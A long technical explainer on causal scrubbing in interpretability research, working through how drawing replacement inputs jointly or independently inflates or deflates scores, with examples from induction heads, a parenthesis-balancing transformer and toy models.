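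Researchers disagree about whether treeification makes the test stricter or only more expressive. It makes the test of a given hypothesis stricter in one sense, because the model must handle mixtures of inputs that tests on the original graph can't produce. It also makes the test more expressive, because it allows claims about single paths. The added strictness is the greater risk for a tester who thinks of B as one component, because the test treats B's copies as interchangeable with those from other inputs even if the tester didn't mean to claim this.

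Causal scrubbing takes exponential compute because of these copies. If a path can either pass through each layer or skip it, 2 layers give 4 paths, 12 layers give 4,096 and 48 layers give about 280 trillion. The amount of compute depends on the size of the interpretation, as Redwood Research noted in a discussion under the original post. Testing a small interpretation of a large network can still be practical, because the algorithm runs irrelevant components in the ordinary way and doesn't split them into paths. Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about its parenthesis model combined up to 51 inputs in one run.

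### A study with one replacement text per example

Redwood Research avoided most of this complexity in its study of induction heads. The language model it studied had two layers of eight attention heads each, and two heads in the second layer were induction heads. A token is a word or part of a word. If token A is followed by token B in a text and A appears again later, an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict B next.

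An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies of the value at that key's position. The researchers first hypothesized that the induction heads' queries and values came from the tokens without passing through the first layer. They also hypothesized that the keys came only from a first-layer head that carries information forward from the previous token.

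The researchers paired each example text with one other text, which they used as the input for every irrelevant path. The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on the chosen examples. Running the induction heads entirely on the other text raised the loss to 0.213. Each score in this study, including the 35% and 86% mentioned earlier, is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers. A score of zero means that the induction heads receive no information from the original text. The scale doesn't use the shuffled-label baseline.

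The researchers scrubbed the queries, keys and values one at a time and then all together. They revised the hypothesis five times:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention patterns from the other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
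| Some first-layer heads run unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, some heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| For keys, the previous-token head's attention is either typical or atypical | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The rise from 76% to 91% came from restoring a correlation within individual heads. Some first-layer heads attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, so their output is nearly the same as if they attended only to the current token. An attention pattern taken from another text puts much of its weight on positions where the original text has no such copy. Running these heads unscrubbed, along with the previous-token head, solved the problem but made the hypothesis less specific. The next version recovered 86% while making a specific claim about what the heads do.

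Other correlations remained in every version because the irrelevant paths shared a text. When the researchers scrubbed everything together, the irrelevant parts of the queries, keys and values in both induction heads came from the same text. If that text contained a repeated phrase, the irrelevant part of a query might match the irrelevant part of a key and draw the head's attention to the wrong place. Using separate texts would make such matches rarer, which could raise the score, but it would also break up activations that normally occur together, which could lower it.

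We can't tell from the scores which effect is larger. Under the first hypothesis, scrubbing queries, keys and values one at a time lowered the score by 49, 21 and 10 percentage points, a total of 80, but scrubbing all three together lowered it by only 65. Damage to one part may have left less for the others to damage, or the shared text may have made the combined replacement less disruptive. The researchers reported no run with separate texts for the irrelevant paths. The last version used further texts, but only for attention patterns, which it matched on whether the head's attention was typical.

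The researchers said they reused the same pairs of texts to reduce the variance of comparisons between experiments. This is a good reason to keep the replacements fixed across experiments, but it doesn't require a single replacement text within a run. They could have assigned several texts to each example, one for each group of irrelevant paths, and reused those in every experiment.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later studied induction heads in the same kind of model, again with one counterfactual input per run, so their results don't show what separate inputs would do either. Their first hypothesis explained 28.2% of the effect and their final one 73.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because they measure the change in loss on each token, so increases on some tokens can't offset decreases on others.

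A researcher at Redwood Research also used a two-input design on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and earlier work had traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The researcher ran the circuit's paths on the original sentence and all other paths on a sentence with the same template but random names. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell to 50% of its original value, and to 22% under a more detailed hypothesis. Both figures varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations larger than the averages.

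One of the method's authors later called these results "mediocre" in a comment under Redwood Research's post. An earlier check, which set everything outside the circuit to its average activation, had preserved 87% of the preference. The researcher thought resampling was more destructive here than averaging, and testing paths was stricter than testing whole components. Even so, the replacement sentence was a mild choice, because the irrelevant paths kept every correlation that came from the template and all received the same pair of wrong names.

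## Predicting how the choice will change the score

A tester can often predict whether independent draws will give a higher or lower score than joint draws. The direction of the difference depends on the remaining correlation between the components and on how the model later uses their activations.

### When the choice makes no difference

If the feature fixes the activations completely, independent resampling has no remaining correlation to break. With two components, the feature only needs to fix one of them, because a constant can't correlate with anything. With more than two, it must fix all but one.

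Even a strong remaining correlation has no effect if the loss is linear in a sum of the components, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For example, a model gives each answer a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose the tester scores the model by its margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. If one attention head adds 3 to the margin on average and another adds 2, together they add 5 on average, whether or not their activations come from the same input. The same holds for any loss that is one function of a plus another function of b.

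Few real tests meet this condition exactly. Log loss, squared error and accuracy are nonlinear in the components' sum. Even the margin is only approximately linear in most language models, because they rescale the sum before computing the logits.

### Averages under squared error

The simplest case in which the choice does matter is a model that averages two noisy copies of a feature. In this invented example, the label is F itself, and the two activations are

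a = F + e₁ and b = F + e₂

The noise terms e₁ and e₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, whatever the value of F. The model outputs (a + b)/2, which equals F + (e₁ + e₂)/2, so its squared error is the square of the averaged noise. On average, this is

original loss = (1 + 1 + 2r)/4 = (1 + r)/2

A joint draw takes e₁ and e₂ from another input with the same F, so they keep their correlation and the loss stays at (1 + r)/2. Independent draws set the correlation to zero, so the loss is 1/2 whatever r was.

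To turn these losses into scores, let F be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Shuffling the labels adds 2 to the original loss, because the output is then independent of the label.

| r | Baseline loss | Original and joint loss | Independent loss | Loss recovered, joint | Loss recovered, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100% | 120% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
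| −0.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100% | 80% |

When r is positive, the two components tend to make the same error on the same input, so averaging them removes little of it. Independent draws replace these shared errors with unrelated ones, which average out better, so the hypothesis scores too high. When r is negative, the errors offset each other in the intact model, and independent draws remove this offset. The hypothesis then loses 20 points even though both components carry F.

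Sampling two correlated terms independently reduces the variance of their sum if the correlation is positive and increases it if the correlation is negative. Redwood Research warns only about the first case, which makes the interpretation look better.

A score of 120% is no better than one of 80%. Redwood Research uses the percentage to help compare losses and treats closeness to 100% as the sign that a hypothesis predicts the model's behaviour well. Both scores are 20 points from 100% because the hypothesis leaves out a correlation. The distance from 100% also depends on how strong the feature is compared with the noise. If F were 0.5 or −0.5 and r were 0.8, the score under independent draws would be 180%.

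### Which correlation to measure

The tester can estimate the remaining correlation from runs of the model without any swaps. To do this, the tester groups the inputs by their value of F, subtracts each group's average from a and b, and averages the product of the two differences. The result is the remaining covariance, which has the same sign as the remaining correlation.

Without the grouping, the correlation can have the wrong sign. In the example with r = −0.8, both activations rise and fall with F, so their correlation over the whole dataset is +0.1. A tester who used only this figure would expect independent draws to raise the score slightly, but they lower it to 80%. For irrelevant components, the correlation over the whole dataset is the right one to use, because their replacement inputs don't have to match on anything.

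The signs of the weights matter as much as the sign of the correlation. If the model outputs w₁a + w₂b and the loss is the squared error, then

joint loss − independent loss = 2 × w₁ × w₂ × (remaining covariance of a and b)

Averaging uses two positive weights, but a model could also recover F by computing 2a − b, where one weight is negative. The noise in its output is then 2e₁ − e₂, with variance 5 − 4r. For r = 0.8, the original and joint losses are both 1.8, because subtracting b cancels some of the noise in a. Independent draws raise the loss to 5 and lower the score to −60%, which makes the hypothesis look worse than shuffled labels. The same shared noise gave a score of 120% when the model averaged its components.

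With many components, even weak correlations add up, because each component is correlated with all the others. If a model averages 40 copies of F, each with noise of variance 1, and the noise in any two copies has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the averaged noise is 0.1225. Independent draws reduce it to 0.025, about a fifth as much.

The formula gives the difference between the two procedures' scores, not how far either score is from the intact model's. Joint draws reproduced the original loss here only because the label depended on F alone. If the noise also carries information about the label, both procedures lose that information and both scores change, but the difference between them still follows the formula.

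### Log loss and confident errors

Researchers more often score language models with log loss, which depends on more than the variance. For a choice between two answers, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of the right answer. This function is convex, like squared error, so shared errors have a similar effect.

In an invented model with two heads and two equally common answers, each head adds 2 to the margin on 80% of inputs and subtracts 2 on the other 20%. The two heads are always wrong on the same inputs, so the intact model has a margin of 4 or −4. If the tester matches only on the right answer, independent draws will often pair a head that is right with one that is wrong, which gives a margin of 0.

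| Margin | Log loss | Frequency, intact or joint | Frequency, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 80% | 64% |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0% | 32% |
| −4 | 4.02 | 20% | 4% |

The average loss falls from 0.82 to 0.39. The shuffled-label baseline is 2.02, so the independent version scores 135%. The loss falls because log loss penalises confident errors heavily and the scrubbed model makes far fewer of them than the intact one, although it is also confidently right less often.

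### Alarms and votes

Many computations react when enough of their inputs are active, rather than adding them up. In these cases, a positive correlation can make independent draws either too harsh or too lenient.

Imagine a model with 40 detectors that raises an alarm if any one of them fires. On an input where nothing is wrong, each detector has a 2% chance of firing by mistake. If all 40 make their mistakes on the same inputs, the model raises a false alarm on 2% of these inputs, and joint draws preserve that rate. Independent draws give each detector its own chance to fire:

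1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

The scrubbed model can raise a false alarm more than half the time even if the tester's only error in describing the detectors was to omit that they make their mistakes on the same inputs.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If no two detectors fire by mistake on the same input, their error rates add up, and the intact model raises a false alarm on 80% of inputs. Independent draws make some of the mistakes coincide and lower the rate to 55%, so the scrubbed model looks better than the intact one.

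The alarm's threshold also affects whether independent draws make the test too harsh or too lenient. If the alarm needed four detectors instead of one, the test would be too lenient, because independent draws would produce false alarms on only 0.8% of inputs, while detectors that always err together would still produce them on 2%.

The inputs so far were all ones that should not raise the alarm. On inputs where something is wrong, extra alarms help. Suppose one detector is enough to raise the alarm, and the detectors again always fire together, this time on half of the inputs that call for an alarm. The intact model detects 50% of these cases, and under independent draws, it detects almost all of them. If the two kinds of input are equally common, accuracy is 74% in the intact model and 72% under independent draws, because the rise in the false-alarm rate from 2% to 55% slightly outweighs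 the gain in detection. A tester who expects this pattern should calculate the score separately for each label.

A majority vote usually benefits from independent draws when the voters share their errors. Suppose five components each report F correctly on 80% of inputs and always err together. Their majority is wrong 20% of the time. With independent draws, it is wrong only when at least three of the five draws happen to be errors:

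10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

The vote removes most of the errors in the scrubbed model and none in the real one. If instead exactly one of the five components is wrong on each input, and each is wrong equally often, the real model's majority vote is always right, and independent draws introduce an error rate of 5.8%.

Independent draws help only when the components are right more than half the time. On a set of harder inputs, where each component is wrong 60% of the time and all are wrong on the same inputs, independent draws raise the majority's error rate from 60% to 68%.

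### Five copies of one check

A voting network can also show how the size of the groups affects the verdict on a false hypothesis. One such network contains five identical copies of a check for whether a number is between 5 and 10, and outputs the majority result. On a dataset of 1, 7 and 18, it outputs True for one input in three.

In a false interpretation, two copies check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and the fifth checks both. Under this interpretation, the output is True if at least four of the five checks pass. This gives the right answer on all three inputs, so we can't detect the mistake from the inputs and outputs alone.

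The tester now scrubs the network and records how often it outputs True. When the reference input is 1, the two supposed lower-bound copies must receive a number below 5, which can only be 1. The fifth copy receives 1 or 18. These three copies all output False, so the majority is False whatever the other two output. When the reference input is 18, the two supposed upper-bound copies and the fifth copy all output False, so the majority is again False.

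The draws matter only when the reference input is 7. The lower-bound copies may then receive 7 or 18, and the upper-bound copies 1 or 7. Each of these four copies actually performs the whole check, so each outputs True half the time. The fifth copy always receives 7 and outputs True, so the majority is True if at least two of the other four output True.

| How the tester draws for the four copies | True when the reference is 7 | True over the dataset |
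|---|---|---|
| No replacement (intact network) | 1 | 1/3 |
| One draw for each copy | 11/16 | 11/48 |
| One draw for each pair | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| One draw for all four | 1 | 1/3 |

With independent draws, 11 of the 16 combinations contain at least two True reports. With one draw for each pair, the two copies always agree, so the majority fails only when both pairs are False, which happens a quarter of the time. Both versions show that the hypothesis is false, and independent draws produce a slightly larger discrepancy.

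If the tester merges all four copies and matches them on both bounds, the only agreeing input is 7. The discrepancy then disappears, and the interpretation no longer includes the false claim about how the copies divide the work.

Testing one pair at a time would also have missed the problem. Replacing the activations of two copies leaves three correct ones, which is still a majority. The output would therefore be the same whether the pair was drawn jointly or independently, even though the remaining correlation within the pair is perfect.

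### Splitting one noise term in two

The correlated components in the examples so far were distinct parts of the model, but a tester can also create perfectly correlated components by writing one term as two. Redwood Research illustrates this with a model from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which studies why single neurons often respond to several unrelated features.

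In the smallest version, one neuron has to handle two independent variables, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The target y and the model's output ỹ are

y = ax₁² + bx₂²

ỹ = (cx₁ + dx₂)² + e

Here a and b are fixed numbers that set the task, and training chooses c, d and e to minimise the squared error. Chan and colleagues expand the square to separate the useful terms from the rest:

ỹ = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂ + e

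The first two terms do what the task requires. The term 2cdx₁x₂ is interference, an error that arises because both variables pass through the same neuron. Scherlis and colleagues show that accepting some interference can be worthwhile when the variables are usually zero and occasionally large, because they are then rarely nonzero at the same time.

Under Redwood Research's hypothesis, the two useful terms explain the model's performance and the interference is irrelevant, so the test takes the interference from a random input. The errors then fall on different examples, but they are as large and as frequent as before, so the average loss stays the same.

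The result changes if the tester writes the interference as cdx₁x₂ + cdx₁x₂ and draws a separate input for each half. The whole term has a variance of 4c²d², but each half has a variance of c²d², so two independent halves add up to only 2c²d². This makes the interference appear half as harmful to the model as it really is. Splitting it into ten equal parts, each with its own input, would make it appear a tenth as harmful.

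Redwood Research gives no numbers for this example, but it is easy to supply some. Let a = b = 1, and let each variable be 0 on eight inputs in nine and otherwise 3 or −3 with equal probability. The best model of this form is

ỹ = 0.8x₁² + 0.8x₂² + 1.6x₁x₂ + 0.4

Its loss is 3.2, of which interference accounts for 2.56. Both variables are nonzero on one input in 81, where the interference is 14.4 or −14.4. After the split, each half contributes an error of 7.2 or −7.2, and the two halves rarely do so in the same run. There are about twice as many errors, but each is half the size and its square is a quarter as large, so interference's contribution to the loss halves to 1.28. The scrubbed loss falls to 1.92. With a baseline of 28.8, the score is 105%.

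Redwood Research's default of one draw for each receiving component prevents this problem unless the tester gives each half its own constant feature.

Redwood Research points out that the hypothesis would also give the wrong loss if the model compensated for the interference. Suppose another component in the numerical example contributed −0.8x₁x₂, cancelling half of the interference. The intact model would have a loss of 1.28. Drawing the interference and the correction from different inputs would make the correction another source of error and raise the loss to 3.84, for a score of 90%. The tester therefore has to draw both terms from the same input or describe the compensation in the hypothesis.

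### What an inflated score can hide

A score of 105% shows that something is wrong, but a second mistake that brings it back to 100% is more dangerous because it hides the first. Redwood Research notes that underestimating the damage done by noise can mask the omission of a real contribution elsewhere in the model.

In the numerical example, suppose a separate component supplies 0.2x₁², a quarter of the useful term 0.8x₁², and the tester overlooks it. The hypothesis then treats this component as irrelevant, so the test replaces its contribution with one from a random input. This raises the loss by 1.28, as much as splitting the interference lowers it.

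| Interference | Component supplying 0.2x₁² | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | included | 3.20 | 100% |
| Two separate draws | included | 1.92 | 105% |
| One draw | overlooked | 4.48 | 95% |
| Two separate draws | overlooked | 3.20 | 100% |

The hypothesis in the last row omits part of the mechanism and misrepresents the noise, yet it scores the same as the correct hypothesis in the first row. The scores match exactly because of the numbers chosen, but even if the two errors only partly offset each other, the omission would look smaller than it is. A tester who refines a hypothesis until the score reaches 100% and then stops is especially likely to end up with offsetting errors like these.

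Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem with components that work against each other. In their example, an induction head adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. The induction head's contribution equals the total, so a tester might conclude that it accounts for all the behaviour and leave out the other components. Chan and colleagues don't expect exact cancellation often, especially on the data the model was trained on, because training would probably have removed a component that only did harm there. But they think it could happen if a tester kept adding helpful components to a hypothesis until it explained the whole score.

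Because of these cases, researchers can't validate a hypothesis simply by randomising every correlation it doesn't mention and accepting it if the score stays high. Redwood Research observes that this would work only if ignoring a correlation could never help the model.

A score can also be inflated without separate draws. Redwood Research gives an example with a single output component, where there is nothing to draw jointly. A model is asked for one bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. On easy inputs, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard inputs, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses on easy inputs and answers "I don't know" on hard ones, which earns 0 points, so it averages 0.25 points overall.

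According to a false hypothesis, the model gives its usual guess on easy inputs and the correct answer on hard ones. To match a hard input whose answer is 1, the tester may draw an easy input on which the model guesses 1. This happens half the time, and each time the scrubbed model earns 10 points for an answer it didn't compute. Its average score rises to about 2.6 points because the matching supplied the missing information. A tester who gets a score above 100% should therefore check what the feature reveals about the label as well as how the components share their draws.

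### Expected errors by correlation and operation

The table gives the usual effect of replacing joint draws with independent ones. "Too lenient" means a false or incomplete hypothesis may pass, and "too harsh" means a correct account of what the components carry may fail.

| What the model does with the components | Remaining correlation | Effect of independent draws | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
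| Anything, if the feature fixes all activations but one | none | none | none from this choice |
| Adds them, with a loss linear in the sum | any | none | none from this choice |
| Averages or adds them, with squared error | positive | loss falls | too lenient |
| Averages or adds them, with squared error | negative | loss rises | too harsh |
| Subtracts one from another, with squared error | positive | loss rises | too harsh |
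| Subtracts one from another, with squared error | negative | loss falls | too lenient |
| Reacts if any one fires | positive | more reactions | too harsh where it should stay silent, too lenient where it should react |
| Reacts if any one fires | negative | fewer reactions | too lenient where it should stay silent, too harsh where it should react |
| Takes a majority of components that are usually right | positive | fewer errors | too lenient |
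| Takes a majority of components that are usually right | negative | more errors | too harsh |
| Uses one to decode another, as in the XOR example | whatever the decoding needs | loss rises | too harsh |

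## A worked case: the parenthesis checker

The induction-head study gave each example one replacement text throughout, so its scores can't be used to compare joint and independent draws. Redwood Research's other main study comes closer to allowing that comparison. It concerns a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses. Over several experiments, the researchers split one part of the model into more and more pieces and drew a replacement input separately for each. The first split made the score much worse, and the later ones improved it.

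### The model and its algorithm

The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each. It reads strings of up to 40 parentheses and estimates the probability that a string is balanced, meaning that each opening parenthesis pairs with a later closing one and none are left over. A start marker sits at position 0, where the model gives its answer. The parentheses begin at position 1, and an end marker follows the last one. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer.

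Chan and colleagues scored each hypothesis on 2,000 scrubbed inputs, drawn from a set of 100,000 random strings, about 26% of them balanced. The intact model is almost perfect on these strings, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to 4.30 and lowers accuracy to 61%. The 39% of answers that are wrong account for nearly all of that loss, so their average loss is about 11. Because the model is very confident, a few mistakes can make up most of a scrubbed loss.

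In earlier work, the researchers had taken the model apart and worked out what they thought it did. At each position, it computes the proportion of opening parentheses from there to the end of the string. It then runs two tests:

- The count test passes if the first parenthesis is an opening one and the proportion at position 1 is exactly one half, so that the string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
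- The horizon test passes if the proportion never exceeds one half at any position.

A string is balanced if it passes both. Strings of four parentheses are enough to show every combination of results:

| String | Proportion at each position | Count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0 | pass | pass |
| `())(` | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | pass | fail |
| `()))` | 1/4, 0, 0, 0 | fail | pass |
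| `)(()` | 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 0 | fail | fail |

According to the researchers, head 0.0 computes the proportions, and the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) turn them into passes and failures. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 both carry the result of the count test to position 0. Head 2.1 carries to position 0 whether any position failed the horizon test.

### Two heads that carry the count test

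The hypothesis assigns heads 1.0 and 2.0 the same feature, so the tester has to choose between drawing one string for both heads and drawing a separate string for each. In experiment 1b, the researchers drew separate strings. Each run used a reference string for the label and four other strings. One supplied head 1.0's output and another supplied head 2.0's, and both had to have the same count result as the reference string. A third, with the same horizon result as the reference string, supplied head 2.1's output. The fourth could be any string in the dataset and supplied everything else that feeds directly into the model's answer. The scrubbed loss was 0.30, which corresponds to 93% of the loss recovered.

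In the previous version, experiment 1a, the researchers matched heads 1.0 and 2.0 only on whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A string such as `)(()` could then supply either head's output when the reference string was balanced. Both heads react to a closing parenthesis at the start, so these draws introduced false evidence of imbalance. The loss was 0.52 and the score was 88%. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody could have told from the 88% alone that the feature was slightly wrong.

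They report no run in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 share a string, so the effect of separate draws on the 93% score is unknown. Separate draws may have made it slightly too high. Both heads supposedly get the count result from head 0.0's output at position 1, which varies with how unequal the numbers of open and close parentheses are. If both heads respond weakly to a small imbalance and strongly to a large one, their outputs stay correlated among strings that fail the test. Separate draws would then pair weak responses with strong ones, and the model would make fewer mistakes than if both responses were weak.

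The heads also differ in ways that would weaken this correlation. On strings that pass the count test but fail the horizon test, head 2.0 pushes the answer towards "unbalanced" about half the time. The researchers have some evidence that head 1.1 detects certain horizon failures and sends this information to head 2.0. Head 1.0 can't receive it, because it is in the same layer as head 1.1. A run with one shared string for heads 1.0 and 2.0 would have shown how much all this matters, with almost no extra work.

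### A separate string for every position

In experiment 1b, head 2.1 ran on one whole string. Experiment 3a tested a more specific hypothesis, that the only information head 2.1 needs from each position is whether the horizon test passes there. The researchers treated heads 1.0 and 2.0 as before but drew a separate string for each position of head 2.1's input. The string for position 7, for instance, had to agree only on whether the proportion at position 7 exceeds one half. In a single run, head 2.1's input could combine pieces of up to 40 strings, not counting the two markers.

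Unrestricted draws would have produced mixtures unlike any real input, so the researchers added conditions. They first drew a string for head 2.1 as a whole, which fixed the length of the mixture. A string could supply position 7 only if it had at least seven parentheses. Otherwise, a short string might have put an end marker in the middle of the mixture. The researchers thought a weaker condition might have been enough, but they didn't try one.

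The end marker needed its own condition, because the model's activation there carries information about the last parenthesis. The researchers found this by replacing one position at a time and looking for patterns in the strings that raised the loss. They then required the string that supplied the end marker to have the right length and last parenthesis, which lowered the loss by about two standard errors. These conditions preserve some correlation between positions, so even the "independent" version of this test was not fully independent.

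The loss rose to 0.97, and the score fell from 93% to 77%. Almost all of the damage was on balanced strings:

| How head 2.1 gets its input | Loss on balanced strings | Loss on unbalanced strings | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One string for all positions (1b) | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| One string for each position (3a) | 3.61 | about 0.04 | 0.97 |

Chan and colleagues don't report the figure of 0.04, but it follows from the other two losses in its row and the 26% share of balanced strings.

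For balanced strings, the table is very close to a pure comparison of joint and independent draws. In experiment 1b, head 2.1 received one balanced reference string, which passes the horizon test at every position. In experiment 3a, it received a piece from a different string at each position, and each piece passed the test at its own position. Apart from the handling of length and the markers, the only change was that the pieces came from different strings, and this made the loss more than five times as large.

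This happens because passing at one position doesn't make a string balanced. About three quarters of the strings in the dataset are unbalanced, and many of them pass the horizon test at most positions. Their activations at those positions sometimes contain a trace of the failure elsewhere. A string that passes everywhere has few such traces, but when the tester draws up to 40 strings, at least one is likely to contain one. Head 2.1 reacts to a failure at any single position, so one trace can change a confident prediction of "balanced" to a confident "unbalanced".

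The scrubbed model classified 85% of strings correctly. Nearly all of its loss was on balanced strings, so it must have classified roughly half of those as unbalanced. By the same calculation as for the 40 detectors in the previous section, a trace in fewer than 2% of draws would be enough to cause this error rate on balanced strings of 40 parentheses.

The same traces help on unbalanced strings, where the model should detect an imbalance, and the loss there fell. In this experiment, that improvement was tiny compared with the increase in loss on balanced strings. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a later evaluation of the method on synthetic graphs with known workings, found that such opposing effects can also cancel completely, so that a false hypothesis recovers the full loss.

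Chan and colleagues call the test "especially strict" for this hypothesis. Rejecting the hypothesis is still correct, because it is false as stated. The activation at a position contains more than the horizon result there, and head 2.1 uses the extra information. But the penalty depends heavily on the number of separate draws. With strings of 10 parentheses, the same small inaccuracy would have produced a much smaller penalty.

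### A more accurate feature

Experiment 3b kept the separate draws and changed the feature. The original hypothesis was that at each position, head 0.0 attends evenly to that position and everything after it, and ignores everything before it. In fact, it also pays some attention to earlier positions. The researchers therefore defined an adjusted proportion:

adjusted proportion = b × (proportion before the position) + (1 − b) × (proportion from the position onwards)

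Here b is the share of attention that goes to earlier positions. The researchers estimated it from the head's attention patterns for each position and string length.

An invented example shows how this affects the draws. In a string of 40 parentheses, 16 of the first 20 are opening ones, as are 9 of the last 20. The ordinary proportion at position 21 is 9/20, or 0.45, so the position passes. With b set to 0.2, the adjusted proportion is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.52, so the position fails. This badly unbalanced string could therefore supply position 21 of a mixture for a balanced reference string in experiment 3a, but not in experiment 3b.

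The new hypothesis still gives the right answer on every string. Head 0.0 always gives the later part of the string more weight than its length alone would give it. If a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, the proportion in one part can exceed one half only if the proportion in the other falls below it, so the adjusted proportion exceeds one half exactly when the ordinary one does. If the numbers are unequal, the count test fails and the horizon result doesn't affect the answer.

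The loss fell from 0.97 to 0.68, again because of the balanced strings, and the score rose from 77% to 84%. With the adjusted feature in experiment 1b, where head 2.1 still ran on one whole string, the loss was 0.33 instead of 0.30, a difference well within sampling error. The error in the original feature therefore showed up only when each position had its own string, where it raised the loss by about 0.29. It did no measurable harm when all positions shared a string.

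### Splitting the input at each position

Head 2.1's input at any position is the sum of five terms: the embedding (the model's initial representation of the symbol at that position), the outputs of the first two attention layers, and the outputs of the first two feed-forward layers. In experiment 3a, all five terms at a position came from the same string. Under the hypothesis of experiment 3d, only the outputs of the first attention layer and the two feed-forward layers carry the horizon result. These three terms came from one agreeing string, and the embedding and the second attention layer's output came from a random one. In experiment 3c, each of the three terms came from a separately drawn agreeing string.

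| Experiment | Strings per position | How the terms share them | Loss ± standard error | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 1 | all five terms together | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3d | 2 | three relevant terms together, two irrelevant terms together | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% | 87% |
| 3c | 4 | three relevant terms separate, two irrelevant terms together | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% | 87% |

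All three experiments used the original horizon test and drew samples separately for each position. The hypotheses of 3d and 3c are more specific than that of 3a and allow more swaps, so the researchers expected lower scores, but the scores went up.

Their explanation is that separate draws "wash out" the traces of imbalance. In experiment 3a, a string with a trace contributes all five terms at its position, so head 2.1 receives the trace at full strength. In experiment 3c, the same string contributes only one or two terms, and the others come from strings that probably have no trace, so the trace may be too weak to activate the head.

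To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that 2% of agreeing strings have a trace, that each of the three relevant terms carries a third of it, and that the head reacts only if it receives at least two thirds of the trace. If one string supplies all three terms, the head reacts at 2% of positions. If three separate strings supply them, at least two must have a trace, which happens at about 0.12% of positions. The effect in the real model was far weaker, so its traces are probably either less evenly spread or often strong enough for the head to react to part of one.

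Independent draws therefore had opposite effects in the same attention head. They raised the loss when made between positions, because a trace at any one position is enough to cause an error, but lowered it when made within a position, because the trace must be mostly intact to cause one.

The standard errors limit how much weight each comparison can bear. If the runs were statistically independent, the differences are:

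- from 3a to 3c, 0.28 ± 0.08
- from 3a to 3d, 0.16 ± 0.08
- from 3d to 3c, 0.12 ± 0.07

The total improvement is over three standard errors, clearly more than chance, but each half of it is borderline. Unfortunately, one of those halves is the difference between 3d and 3c, the cleanest comparison in the study. Both treat the irrelevant terms the same way and differ only in whether three components with the same feature share a string. The step from 3a to 3d changes two things: the embedding and the second attention layer's output come from a different string, and they no longer have to match on the horizon result. Dropping that condition should, if anything, have raised the loss, so the separate draw is still the more likely reason for the improvement.

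### Why the researchers rejected the higher scores

Chan and colleagues don't accept the gains in 3c and 3d as legitimate. A hypothesis that allows separate draws also allows shared ones, so an adversary could ask for one agreeing string to supply all five terms at each position. That test is experiment 3a, which scored 77%. Someone who believes the hypothesis of 3c or 3d has no grounds to object to it, so the higher score reflects a lucky mixture of draws, not a better account of the model.

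The argument is convincing, and comparing experiments 3b and 3c strengthens it. Experiment 3b reached a loss of 0.68 by describing the model's computation more accurately. Experiment 3c reached 0.69 with the less accurate feature, by cutting the activations into smaller pieces. Both score 84%, so a researcher who saw only the scores couldn't tell the real improvement from the spurious one. Evidence from outside the scrubbing experiments also supports 3b. The highest adjusted proportion in a string tracks head 2.1's effect on the answer much more clearly than the highest ordinary proportion does.

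### One layer's output shared across positions

A variant of 3d took the second attention layer's output at all positions from a single random string, instead of a new one for each position. The loss went up by an unreported amount.

Sharing a string made alarms more common, possibly because this layer's evidence is weak at each position and matters only when many positions carry it together. A random string is unbalanced about three times in four, and sharing it keeps its evidence intact. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If one trace at any position were enough to set off the head, sharing a string should have made alarms rarer, because the traces would be concentrated in fewer runs.

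They use the variant to make a point about experimental design. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the second attention layer's output helps carry the horizon result. Under one hypothesis it does, so its output at each position comes from that position's agreeing string. Under the other it is irrelevant, so any string will do. If the tester now uses one random string for the irrelevant output at every position, the second test differs from the first in more than the claim about relevance:

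| Test | Same string as the other terms at that position? | Same string at every position? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | yes | no | 0.97 |
| 3d | no | no | 0.81 |
| Variant of 3d | no | yes | above 0.81 |

Going straight from 3a to the variant would have combined a change that lowers the loss with one that raises it. The researchers would have seen only the net effect, which could have been close to zero even if both changes mattered. Because they also ran 3d, they could separate the two effects.

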